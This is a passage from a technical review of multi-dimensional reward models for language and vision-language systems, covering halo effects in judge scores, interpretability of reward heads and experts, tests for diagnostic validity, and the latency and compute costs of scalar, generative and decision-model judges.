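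A dimension score has to meet four conditions to diagnose a bad answer. It has to track the quality it names, so factuality should be low for answers with false claims and high for answers without them. It also has to be independent, meaning it can change while the other scores stay the same. If an answer's factuality score would also fall when its layout got worse, a low score could point to either fault. The score must also have contributed to the verdict, or it describes the answer without explaining why it won or lost. Finally, acting on the score has to repair the fault. If a developer corrects a false figure from 300 watt-hours to 100, users should get a better answer, not just one with a higher score.

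Tracking and independence are easy to confuse because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. A head that measured only general quality would correlate with factuality across a large test set, but it would fail where developers most need a diagnosis, on answers like B that are good in most respects and wrong in one.

### Swapping the labels for factuality and style

Suppose a developer accidentally swaps the names of these two scores in a finished reward model. Each number keeps its weight, so B now shows 0.9 for factuality and 0.2 for style. With the first set of weights from the earlier example, B's total is still 0.75 and A's is still 0.72. Because no total changes, pairwise accuracy, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning give the same results. But the developer, seeing the low style score, would polish B's wording and leave the false limit in place.

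Someone could also swap two dimension names throughout VL-MDR's labels before training. Each head would then learn the other's task, but the combined reward would be about as accurate as it is now, because the names affect VL-MDR only through the judges, who read them when they labelled the pairs.

The benchmark and training results that Chen and colleagues report couldn't reveal such a swap, because they all use the combined reward. In the training experiment, LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote six responses to each prompt, VL-MDR picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its score on a hallucination benchmark rose from 3.2 to 4.2. Pairs chosen by Skywork-VL-Reward, a scalar model, also raised the score to 4.2, and on the other three benchmarks the two reward models led to results within 0.3 points of each other. The experiment therefore gives little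 evidence that dimension labels help to repair a model, though the researchers suggest that the labels helped to catch errors a scalar model might miss.

A swap in ArmoRM would be easier to find, since its heads are trained on ratings. A developer could compare the honesty head's output with honesty ratings held out of training. This comparison is a good test of tracking, but a weak test of independence if raters who give an answer high marks for honesty usually give it high marks for helpfulness too. The Structural Reward Model's table of bad cases doesn't test tracking or independence.

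### Measuring a halo effect

A halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences scores that should be separate. Researchers in educational measurement have studied it in essay markers for decades. A marker who likes an essay's argument may also score its grammar generously.

A correlation between two scores isn't enough to show a halo effect, because students who argue well often write grammatically too. Measuring the effect requires separating the correlation already present in the texts from the correlation the rater adds. Two studies published in 2026 do this in different ways. Both tested language models prompted to score texts, so their results don't directly show how the heads of a reward model behave. But they are relevant to VL-MDR's training labels, which also came from prompted language models.

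Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, look at texts whose qualities diverge. Their measure, CorrGap, needs human scores on every dimension. For a target dimension i, each text t gets the value

Δ(t, i) = | p_i(t) − average of p_k(t) over the other dimensions k |

where p is the text's percentile among all texts, according to the human scores. Answer B would have a large Δ for factuality, since it ranks low there and high elsewhere. Among texts with the same human score on the target dimension, the half with the larger Δ goes into one group and the rest into another. CorrGap is the difference between the two groups in how well the judge's scores correlate with the human ones:

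CorrGap_i = | corr(small Δ) − corr(large Δ) |

If the judge assesses factuality alone, it should do about equally well in both groups. If the other dimensions influence its factuality score, it should do worse in the group where they conflict with factuality.

As a check, Li and Chaturvedi applied the measure to FactScore, which splits a summary into small claims and counts how many the source document supports. Fluency can hardly affect this count. On news summaries, FactScore's gap was 0.05 to 0.06 with three language models, and none was statistically significant. When the same models reasoned in writing and then scored factual consistency, the gaps were 0.12 to 0.22, all significant.

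They then tested 24 combinations of a language model and a scoring method on 18 dimensions from four tasks. Every combination had significant gaps on at least six of the 18, and in every significant case the judge did worse on the texts whose qualities diverged. On news summaries, 22 of the 24 combinations had significant gaps on all four dimensions (relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency). Larger models agreed better with people overall, but their gaps weren't reliably smaller.

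The significance test may be somewhat too lenient. For artificial scores with no dependence, the average p-value was about 0.24, whereas a two-sided test should average 0.5. An average near 0.24 would be expected if the test used the smaller of the two tail probabilities, which would make about 10% of independent dimensions count as significant at the usual 5% level. That could account for roughly two of the 18 dimensions in each combination, but not for six or more.

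Telling the judge to ignore the other dimensions made almost no difference. Li and Chaturvedi had more success with DimCheck, which deletes evidence about other dimensions from the judge's written reasoning and asks for a new score. For example, the judge had called a football summary "disjointed" while assessing its relevance. DimCheck still reduced the average gap by only 10 to 15%. Some irrelevant sentences probably survived, but it also seems likely that much of the dependence never appeared in the reasoning.

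The human scores could also contain a halo effect. Li and Chaturvedi argue against a strong one because annotators agreed with each other about equally often in both groups. This would rule out a halo that affects each annotator differently, but annotators who all like well-written summaries could share the same bias and still agree.

### Why the essay comparison changed direction

The other study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), is a pre-registered audit by an independent researcher. Twelve language-model judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, and the halo measure is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies.

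Halo averaged 0.264 across the language-model judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. In the audit's comparison group, trained human raters scoring English essays, it was near zero on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. The models therefore seem to have at least as much halo as people do.

Sunkavalli considers that comparison superseded because the judges and the human raters had scored different essays, in different languages and on different scales. In a later check, language models scored the two English sets on the same traits as the human raters, and a single statistical model covered both the language models and the human raters.

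| Essays | Language models, range | Language models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Now the human raters show more halo than most of the language models. But the check wasn't pre-registered, and Sunkavalli commissioned it after seeing the first result, so he leaves the question open. The same human raters' halo figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model covered only them, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also covered the language models. Halo figures from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same texts, traits and calibration.

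Comparing each judge with itself avoids this problem. When six cheaper language models scored each competency in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Giving all the scores in one response therefore seems to contribute to the halo. Li and Chaturvedi's results are mixed. Scoring all dimensions together increased the average gap from 0.16 to 0.21 for Qwen3-32B, hardly changed it for Llama-3.3-70B and slightly reduced it for Gemma-3-27B.

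Heads on a shared backbone resemble a judge who gives all the scores at once, since they all take the same vector as input. If that vector mostly encodes how good the response is overall, every head can reduce its training loss by predicting overall quality. Most of ArmoRM's scores rose with verbosity, but as with the essays, the correlation alone doesn't show how much of this was bias.

### VL-MDR's consistent labels

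For each pair in VL-MDR's data, Chen and colleagues counted how many of the judges' three dimension labels agreed with the overall label. For comparison, the last column below is calculated by assuming that a judge forms one overall impression and copies it to each dimension, with an independent 15.2% chance each time of marking something else.

| Dimensions that match the overall label | Share of pairs | Copied impression |
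|---|---|---|
| Three | 64.3% | 60.9% |
| Two | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| One | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| None | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Chen and colleagues take the high agreement as validating their annotation. A halo would also produce high agreement, and the last column, which assumes a judge who ignores the individual dimensions, comes fairly close to the real distribution. The small excess of pairs with only one match suggests that the judges sometimes separated the dimensions. The table isn't enough to tell a halo from valid annotation, because a response from a much better model may actually win on location, counting and attributes at once.

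Some of the agreement between the dimension scores and the overall verdict also comes from the labelling prompt, because judges gave both in the same response and had instructions to base the verdict mainly on the scores. A judge who follows those instructions will usually give a verdict that matches the scores, whether or not the scores are right.

In the ablation, training on dimension labels added 2.09 points of accuracy. But about 85% of the dimension labels match the overall label, so much of the added signal repeats what the model already learns from the overall winner. Only the other 15% could teach a head to tell counting from location. They include ties, which made up 18.3% of the labels for object location and 17.4% for counting. To check the labels that aren't ties, researchers could have people label a sample of pairs in which the judges' dimensions disagree, with a different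 person for each dimension.

### Which scores produced the verdict

In a weighted sum, a developer can calculate exactly how much each score contributed to the total. With the first set of weights, B beats A by 0.03. If B had A's style score and everything else stayed the same, B would drop from 0.75 to 0.63 and lose. The developer can therefore see that B won because of its style score and despite its factuality score.

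The calculation starts from the scores, so it doesn't show what produced them. B's style score might be high because of B's layout, or because the network associates longer answers with good style. Finding out requires looking inside the backbone. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides an open-source library for doing this with reward models.

The library uses the fact that a scalar score is linear in the last internal vector h, and that h is the sum of what each component of the network adds:

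r = w · h + b = b + w · (embedding) + Σ_j w · (output of component j)

Each term in the sum looks like one component's contribution. To test whether it is, Nadaf used activation patching, which meant running the model on the preferred response, replacing one component's activity with its activity on the rejected response, and measuring how much the reward changed. If the terms showed which components mattered, ranking the components by their terms would give a similar order to ranking them by the change in reward.

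Across 64 components, the rank correlation between a component's term in the sum and its effect when replaced averaged −0.256 for a scalar model from the Skywork series and −0.027 for ArmoRM. For one pair in the Skywork model, the last feed-forward layer had the largest term (5.60), but the first feed-forward layer had by far the largest effect when replaced (30.31). Later layers can often compensate for a change in one of them, while everything downstream depends on the first layer.

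These averages rest on three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The result shows that a term in an exact sum can be a poor guide to causes, which is a good reason to test a dimension score by intervening on it. It doesn't show that ArmoRM's 19 heads are misleading, because the three names refer to groups of test pairs, not to the heads.

Nadaf also found that ArmoRM's most prominent components varied more between groups of pairs than those of the scalar Skywork model. The overlap between groups' top ten components was 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM and 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork. This is mildly encouraging for a design meant to judge different qualities differently, though the gate could produce the same pattern by reacting to the type of prompt.

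### A high weight without a difference

The gate's weights alone are an even less reliable explanation of a verdict. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for reward models with learned experts, which are scoring heads without names or dimension labels. A router weights the experts based on the prompt, as ArmoRM's gate does for its named objectives, and the reward is the weighted sum of their scores.

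After training, researchers name an expert by having a language model summarise examples of what it does. Earlier work used the prompts with the highest routing weights, but those only show which prompts the expert receives. An expert that gets most of the weight on questions about air travel might be named "travel advice", which doesn't show whether it prefers correct limits or friendly explanations.

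Their alternative is to choose response pairs by contribution contrast:

c_k = π_k(x) · | r_k(x, preferred) − r_k(x, rejected) |

Here π_k(x) is the weight of expert k for the prompt x, and r_k is its score. If an expert with a weight of 0.7 gives the two power-bank answers 0.60 and 0.58, its contrast is 0.014. An expert with a weight of 0.2 that gives them 0.9 and 0.2 has a contrast of 0.14, ten times as much. The same calculation would be useful for ArmoRM. In the request for synonyms of "beautiful", code complexity had the largest weight, but it would not have affected the ranking if both responses scored the same on it.

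Wang and colleagues used preference data from Reddit to compare three ways of choosing examples from the same trained model: by routing weight, by the difference in the expert's scores, and by contribution contrast.

| Examples chosen by | Expert agrees with the full model | Removing the expert changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% |
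| Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 7.9% |

Contribution contrast does best on agreement, partly because the total tends to have the same sign as an expert's term when that term is large. The right-hand column measures the effect of removing an expert, and the three methods are about equal there. Even on the pairs where an expert contributed most, removing it left the model's choice unchanged more than 90% of the time. Other experts evidently preferred the same response, so a single expert's preference doesn't explain most of these choices.

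The method gives better descriptions than routing weights do. A language model used each description to judge new examples, and on the Reddit data its judgments had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts' real contrasts. When the descriptions were based on routing weights, from a model trained for that purpose, the judgments had a correlation of 0.34 with those weights.

### Names given after training

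Some researchers doubt that the dimensions should be fixed in advance. Labels are expensive, annotators interpret the dimensions differently, and a predefined list can omit the fault that matters. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, add that a named score is opaque. A helpfulness score of 0.6, for example, doesn't show which properties of the response produced it.

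Their model, SARM, finds its own features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. For Llama-3 8B, the set has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at a time. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the middle layer's vectors at the ends of sentences. They then removed the layers above it and trained a linear head on ordinary preference pairs:

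r = Σ_i w_i · z_i

where z_i is how strongly feature i is active and w_i is its learned weight. Afterwards, GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and described what they had in common. One feature, "calculations and programming", has a positive weight. Another, for derogatory or offensive text, has a negative one.

In their main experiment, the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while rewards for all other responses hardly moved. This is evidence that the feature contributes selectively. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, changing one weight cannot affect responses that lack that feature, so the experiment tested whether the feature is active mainly in the kind of response it is named for. The result is for one feature, which the researchers had selected because it was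 most strongly associated with safe responses.

SARM's weak point is the names it gives its features. One of the three passages shown for "ethical considerations" is a stock offer to answer further questions. When Wang and colleagues reran SARM for *Beyond Routing Weights*, its descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the features' behaviour on one dataset and 0.16 on another. They were testing a competitor's method in a single run, but a correlation near zero means that the names hardly predict when a feature will be active. SARM's developers don't have to pay for dimension labels and may discover a fault that nobody thought to list, but they have no guarantee that any feature corresponds to factuality. The false 300 in answer B might not activate any feature that a correct 100 wouldn't.

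The same group published a study of learned experts in June 2026. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, added three terms to the training loss. One encourages the router to rely on few experts per prompt, and another keeps all the experts in use across prompts. The third penalises correlation between the experts' preferences, which makes independence a training goal:

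L_div = average over pairs i, j of corr(Δ_i, Δ_j)²

with Δ_i the difference between expert i's scores for the two responses. In a test on Reddit questions from four known categories, the average correlation between experts fell from 0.59 to 0.01. The share of each expert's 50 most typical prompts that belonged to its main category, which they call purity, rose from 60.8% to 84.8%. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below a model with a single head. The separated experts were also easier to recombine for an individual user. With 50 examples of that user's preferences, accuracy improved by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the same architecture without the extra terms.

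The categories were academic, professional, cooking and fiction, which makes diagnosis difficult. Experts of this kind identify a question's topic, so they might show that the power-bank question is about travel but not that B's limit is false. A penalty on correlation could also go too far if developers applied it to named dimensions. Factuality and relevance are sometimes both low for the same reason, and forcing their scores apart would make at least one of them wrong.

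Ordinary reward models may already contain information about named qualities. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench to look for it. They freeze a reward model, take its vector at the end of a response and train a linear classifier on that vector to predict a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". Five of the six dimensions come from the HelpSteer ratings, and the sixth is harmlessness.

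On the easier version, with two labels per dimension, one of the best models reached 90.9% for harmlessness, 72.6% for correctness and 69.9% for coherence. These scores may be high partly because the labels are uneven. Five reward models, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, all score exactly 90.9% for complexity. Most likely, their classifiers always give the more common answer, in which case the score doesn't measure anything about the models.

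A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the reward model may not use it. Wang and colleagues also offer a way to find which dimensions a model relies on. They measure the distance from a new response's vector to the typical vectors for each label, and take a short distance as a sign of reliance. But a vector could be close to the typical vector for "correct" even if the reward head used none of the information that distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones.

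ArmoRM's heads are very similar to these probes, since both are linear and read a frozen reward model. But ArmoRM's gate combines the heads' outputs into the reward, so the scores affect the verdict. The probes are more convenient because developers can apply them to an existing model without changing its verdicts, but they can't explain those verdicts by themselves.

### Tests that could establish a diagnosis

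The most informative test would be to edit one quality of an answer and record how every score changes. Two edits to the power-bank answers are enough to distinguish sound scores from swapped labels and from a halo effect.

| Edit | Sound scores | Swapped labels | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the limit in B to 100 watt-hours | Factuality rises | Style rises | Both rise |
| Rewrite A in B's friendly style | Style rises | Factuality rises | Both rise |

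With more dimensions, the results form a grid of edits against scores. If the scores are good, each edit greatly changes the score for the dimension it targets and barely changes the others. Some exceptions would be legitimate, such as a small rise in relevance after a factual correction, so the researchers would need people to say beforehand which scores each edit should change. They would also have to check that the edits change nothing else in the answer.

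RM-Bench varies correctness and presentation separately across its answers, so a developer could run a factuality head on all six answers to a prompt and check whether the score changes with correctness or with formatting. For models that score images, a similar set could pair one photo with descriptions that differ only in the stated number of objects.

The published results for VL-MDR don't include a test of this kind, and those for ArmoRM and the Structural Reward Model don't seem to either. Several other systems have passed part of such a test. Editing SARM's single safety feature changed the intended rewards and left the rest alone, although the researchers edited the model rather than the answers. FactScore showed no significant dependence on other qualities, but it is an evaluation metric with one dimension. RewardAgent has perhaps the best result for separate checks. Replacing either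 check lowered accuracy mainly on the benchmarks that matched it, so swapped labels would have been exposed. But this result concerns average accuracy, so it doesn't show that a low score identifies the fault in a particular answer.

Testing whether dimension scores help repair bad answers requires a separate experiment. A language model could revise some bad answers after being told which dimension scored lowest, and revise a control group after being given a randomly chosen dimension instead. Independent raters who don't see the reward model's scores would then judge whether the original fault is gone. If the true names worked no better than random ones, the scores would have no diagnostic value, however accurate the total was. RationalRewards comes closest to this experiment, since revisions based on its critiques improved images more than rewriting the request without looking at the first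 image. That comparison shows that seeing the image helped, but not that the dimension scores did, because the critiques also described the faults in words.

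## What each verdict costs to compute

The critiques that helped image generators improve their edits take much longer to produce than a list of scores. A model has to write a critique one token at a time, whereas VL-MDR computes its 21 scores in a single forward pass. The difference matters because a reward model may judge millions of responses in one training run.

Cost can mean latency, total computation or money. Latency is the time between sending a response to the reward model and getting the verdict. Total computation is all the arithmetic the processors do. The developer spends money either to rent those processors or to use a company that hosts the model and charges by the token.

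Whether latency or throughput matters more depends on the use. Latency matters to a user waiting for the best of 16 answers, while throughput, the number of verdicts per hour, matters to a developer filtering a dataset overnight. Reinforcement learning is in between, because the optimiser has to wait for a whole batch of rewards, but the reward model can judge the responses in parallel.

### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

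A language model can process a finished text in parallel because each token attends only to earlier tokens, which are all available from the start. It computes the first layer for every token at once, then the second layer, and so on. A longer text requires more arithmetic but no more sequential steps.

Writing is different because each new token is part of the input for the next one. The model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, so it doesn't reprocess the whole text each time, but every new token still needs its own pass through all the layers.

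Writing a verdict one token at a time also makes poor use of the hardware. An 8B model (one with 8 billion parameters) takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the GPU has to move nearly all of that from its memory to its processors for each pass through the model. At 2 terabytes per second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA A100, each transfer takes 8 milliseconds. The model can read a 1,000-token text with one transfer, but it needs a new one for every token it writes.

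Servers reduce this waste by batching, or handling many requests in the same pass. With 32 rationales in progress, one transfer of the parameters serves 32 new tokens, so the GPU may finish close to 32 times as many rationales per hour. But a 500-token rationale still takes 500 passes, so no individual verdict arrives sooner. Batching helps a scalar reward model less, because a single long text already keeps the processors fairly busy.

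### An illustration with 8B models

Suppose every model has 8 billion parameters, and the prompt and response together have 1,000 tokens. Each model does about 16 billion arithmetic operations for every token it reads or writes, so the number of tokens is a reasonable measure of total computation. For the times in the table, assume that reading 1,000 tokens takes 0.1 seconds, writing one token takes 0.01 seconds, and each side model has its own GPU.

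| Design | Tokens processed | Sequential writing steps | Waiting time | Total GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar or multi-head | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Generative, 500-token rationale | 1,500 | 500 | 5.1 s | 5.1 s |
| Five side models and a main model | 7,000 | 100 | 1.25 s | 5.65 s |
| Generative, eight votes in one batch | 5,000 | 500 | 5.1 s | 5.1 s |

In the design with side models, each of the five reads 1,000 tokens and writes a 100-token note, for a total of 5,500 tokens. The main model then reads the original text and the notes, which adds 1,500. Because the side models write at the same time, the verdict takes about a quarter as long as the generative model's. But the design uses nearly five times as much computation as the generative model, mostly because six models read the same text.

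The side models of the Structural Reward Model could share one copy of their base parameters, since LoRA only adds small matrices to them. Each side model would still have to process the text separately, because its LoRA matrices change the internal vectors it computes from the text.

Voting over eight samples hardly changes the waiting time if the server reads the text once and writes all eight rationales in one batch, though the votes can't all be counted until the longest rationale is finished. If the server reads the text separately for each sample, the total rises to 12,000 tokens. If it also writes the rationales one after another, the verdict takes about 40 seconds.

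The table makes voting look almost free because its figures assume an otherwise idle GPU. On a busy server, the eight rationales take up batch space that other requests could have used, so the number of tokens is a better guide to what the developer pays, and eight votes cost more than three times as much as one.

For best-of-16 selection, a scalar reward model processes 16 × 1,000 = 16,000 tokens and can score all 16 candidates at the same time. The five side models and their main model process 112,000 tokens. A pairwise generative model needs 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament. If the prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 800, each comparison processes 1,800 input tokens and generates 500, so all 15 take 34,500 tokens. That is far fewer than the side models need, but the tournament's four rounds must run one after another, which requires 2,000 sequential steps and takes about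 20 seconds.

### Timings for the Structural Reward Model

The appendix to *Structural Reward Model* reports how many seconds each design takes to judge 1,000 samples.

| Reward model | Public data | Industrial data |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| Generative | 92.5 | 106.1 |
| Structural Reward Model | 22.8 | 25.4 |

At the rates for public data, judging a million responses would take 5.2 hours with the scalar model, 6.3 hours with the Structural Reward Model and 25.7 hours with the generative one. Liu and colleagues conclude that their design is up to four times as fast as a generative reward model. They don't name the hardware or the generative model, so readers can't check whether the three designs had equal resources or whether the generative model wrote unusually long rationales.

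The appendix attributes the speed to running all the side models and the main model in parallel, which also conflicts with the design. The main model reads the side models' notes, so it can't begin judging a response until they have finished writing about it.

A pipeline would resolve the conflict, because the side models could write notes on the next responses while the main model judges the current one. With enough GPUs for the side models, the time per 1,000 samples would depend only on the main model, which has a longer text to read. An increase of 22%, from 18.7 to 22.8 seconds, would be consistent with notes that lengthen the input by about 22%.

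If that is how the team measured it, the figures are correct for throughput, but they leave out the hardware for the side models and don't measure how long one verdict takes. In the illustration, the design with side models takes about 12 times as long as a scalar model to produce one verdict and processes seven times as many tokens. The fourfold advantage over a generative model is plausible, but near-equality with a scalar model is plausible only for throughput. Liu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that their design needs more computation than a scalar reward model.

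### Timings for VL-MDR

Chen and colleagues ran each reward model on all of VL-RewardBench five times, using a single NVIDIA H20 GPU, and reported the average in GPU-hours.

| Reward model | Type | GPU-hours | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Scalar | 0.216 | 68.8 |
| VL-MDR | 21 dimensions | 0.218 | 71.8 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Scalar | 0.273 | 68.6 |
| UnifiedReward | Generative | 0.399 | 66.6 |
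| LLaVA-Critic | Generative | 0.423 | 44.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Generative, with reasoning | 0.518 | 71.8 |

On one GPU, VL-MDR took about 13 minutes to complete the benchmark and UnifiedReward-Think took about 31, with equal macro accuracy. The difference between VL-MDR and the scalar Skywork model is much smaller than the variation between runs.

This is expected, because VL-MDR's small heads run only on the vectors at the end of the question and the response. For a 1,000-token input, they add a few millionths to the backbone's arithmetic.

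UnifiedReward-Think took only 2.4 times as long as VL-MDR, a much smaller gap than in the illustration, probably in part because every model has to process the image, which can be a large share of the input. Wu and colleagues found a far larger gap for text. Their Qwen3-8B model took 0.117 seconds when it gave its verdict in the first token and 27.0 seconds when it reasoned in writing first, which is 230 times as long. Their 4B model took about 460 times as long when it reasoned first.

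The compute needed for a written rationale therefore ranges from 2.4 times that of a direct score in one test to several hundred times in another. The ratio depends on the lengths of the input and the rationale and on how many requests the server handles together, so a claim that one design is "four times faster" is hard to interpret without those details.

### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

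Wu and colleagues designed their Fast-Slow Thinking reward model, from March 2026, to save written reasoning for pairs on which it has little confidence in its first token. It measures that confidence in two ways. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

C_I = | P(A) − P(B) |

The second looks at the 20 most probable tokens other than "A" and "B", and averages their negative log probabilities:

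C_T = −(1/20) Σ log P(token)

A low C_I means the model is undecided between the responses. A low C_T means it gives noticeable probability to tokens that aren't verdicts, which Wu and colleagues also treat as a sign of uncertainty. The threshold for each measure is its average over training examples that the model judged correctly. For the 8B model, the thresholds are 0.642 for C_I and 15.1 for C_T.

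For example, if the model gives "A" a probability of 0.62 and "B" 0.37, C_I is 0.25, well below its threshold. The system then starts the reasoning by adding the word "tie" to the prompt and letting the model continue. It keeps the cached results for the prompt and both responses, so the model only has to process the added token. This cuts the time to the first token of reasoning from 94 to 36 milliseconds, a small reduction compared with the seconds the rationale takes.

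According to the paper, reasoning starts only when both measures are below their thresholds, but the reported savings are inconsistent with that rule. Requiring both measures to be low would start reasoning less often than using either one alone, and so save more tokens. Yet the combined rule saves fewer tokens than either measure alone on all three benchmarks and for both model sizes. Assuming the thresholds were the same, the experiments must have started reasoning when either measure was low.

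The table compares the 8B model under the combined rule with the same model reasoning about every pair. Wu and colleagues measured the time on one A100, with one request at a time.

| Benchmark | Tokens saved | Time saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 39.1% | 44.0% | +0.1 |
| RM-Bench | 22.3% | 35.2% | −0.3 |
| JudgeBench | 6.2% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Average | 22.5% | 27.1% | +0.1 |

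On average, the model uses 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasons, with about the same accuracy (84.3% compared with 84.2%). Without any reasoning, its accuracy is 77.6%. It saves almost no tokens on JudgeBench, where the questions are hard and fewer than one in ten verdicts have high enough confidence to be accepted without reasoning. A developer who mainly needs a judge for hard questions would therefore gain very little.

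The rule may also be too cautious for JudgeBench. With C_I as the only test, the model saved 28.8% of the tokens there, and its accuracy was 73.4% compared with 73.0%. That difference is about three cases out of 700, so it could easily be chance. On RM-Bench, using C_I alone also saved more tokens, but accuracy was one point lower than with full reasoning.

The confidence rule also misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. The model might prefer the polished power-bank answer with a probability of 0.97 and never reason about the false limit. Such cases were rare in the tests. Wu and colleagues count 1,523 first-token errors that reasoning would have corrected, and the rule triggered reasoning for 1,459 of them. Another table in the paper lists 1,803 correctable errors, so the exact rate is uncertain. The rate is also high partly because the rule sent about 61% of all cases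 to reasoning.

The remaining 39% of verdicts come without a rationale. A developer who uses a generative reward model because its rationales help to find faults learns no more from those verdicts than from a scalar score.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between samples, instead of token probabilities, to decide when to reason at length. Its system, E-GRM, first writes five short answers in parallel. If at least four agree, it returns the answer they share. Otherwise it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

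On MATH, a set of competition problems, 58% of the items needed no long reasoning. The paper's text claims that this cut latency by 62% and computation by 49%, but in its ablation average latency fell only from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds (35%) and computation from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations (33%). The 49% is the increase in computation when the trigger is removed. The 62% matches neither the decrease nor the increase in latency or computation.

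The model was also more accurate with the trigger (78.4%) than when it always reasoned at length (75.2%). Xue and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can introduce errors into simple problems. The Fast-Slow model's results on JudgeBench fit this explanation, since its first-token verdict was right and its reasoned verdict wrong in 18.1% of cases.

Agreement among five answers is stronger evidence in a maths problem than in a choice between two responses. Different mistakes in a calculation usually give different results, so four matching answers are unlikely to be an accident. But if a judge picks A or B at random, at least four of five verdicts will agree 37.5% of the time. A developer who applied this trigger to preference pairs would probably need more samples or a stricter threshold, and either would reduce the compute saved.

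### Moving the reasoning into training

Distillation moves the reasoning into training. A large model reasons about the training examples, and a smaller one learns to give the same scores directly. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to images generated from text. It is a structured reward model because human annotators scored the images on text-image alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, from 1 to 5 in half points.

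For each dimension, a 27B teacher writes its reasoning and then assigns a probability q(s) to each possible score s. The final score is the expected value

μ = Σ s · q(s)

If the teacher gives a probability of 0.3 to a score of 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.1 to 5, the average score is 3.8. The 9B student learns to predict the same probabilities from the prompt and the image, without the reasoning. Unlike a single score, the probabilities also show when the teacher was unsure.

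On the team's own test set, the teacher agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time and the student 88.6%. Jin and colleagues rate the student's efficiency as "high" and the teacher's as "low". By a rough calculation, with a 1,000-token input and a 500-token rationale, the student needs about 4.5 times less arithmetic than the teacher, and it doesn't write a rationale. The teacher's reasoning is a one-time computation, so the total saving grows with the number of images the student judges. But the student returns only scores, so a developer who wants to know why realism got a 2 has to run the teacher again.

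Processing a long input can also add a lot of computation to each verdict. The project's annotators used a guide with 15 to 20 example images for every score on every dimension. Even with 15 images of 1,024 tokens each, including the guide in the reward model's input would take 4 × 5 × 15 × 1,024 = 307,200 tokens per verdict, not counting instructions. Training the model on the annotators' scores also avoids this computation.

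### Decision models as rubric judges

A decision model answers fixed questions about a text by returning probabilities, without generating any text. For the power-bank answer B, a developer could ask whether the stated limit is correct and whether the tone is friendly, and get probabilities of, say, 0.1 and 0.9. The model resembles a reward model with one head per dimension, but the developer supplies the criteria as text with each request, so a new criterion needs no training.

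In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether decision models can replace language models that score responses against a list of criteria. They began in September with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, and in October added Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight model based on Qwen3.8-27B. The language-model judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their vendors' cheaper, faster lines.

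All the judges assessed the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs, which came from seven benchmarks with human ratings and were split into nine test sets. Two sets have yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly use graded scales. In the main runs, the language models judged one criterion per request, while the decision models judged all the criteria for a text at once. The table shows the total cost and time, along with percentage accuracy on four of the nine sets.

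| Judge | Cost | Time | Chemistry answers (yes or no) | Health chatbot replies (yes or no) | Learner essays (graded) | Assistant replies (graded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.063 | 29 s | 81.0 | 77.1 | 13.4 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about $1.80 | 859 s | 77.8 | 70.4 | 14.1 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about $20 | 950 s | 76.1 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about $4.20 | 6,298 s | 79.2 | 76.4 | 15.0 | 46.8 |

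The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev and took 30 to 220 times as long, even though they usually had more requests running at the same time. Part of the difference comes from resending the text for every criterion. But when Rao and Callison-Burch gave the language models all the criteria in one request, the cheapest model still cost 16 times as much as Jev.

Across both ways of asking, the language models cost 18 to 357 times as much as the Decider. The Decider's speed advantage was smaller, at 5 to 68 times, largely because Perplexity limits how many requests a customer can send per second.

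These costs are list prices, which don't directly measure computation. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and Perplexity $0.02, and neither charges for output. A new company may price low to attract customers, and an established one may add a large margin. Still, a model that writes no explanation avoids sequential decoding, so much of the price difference probably reflects a difference in computation.

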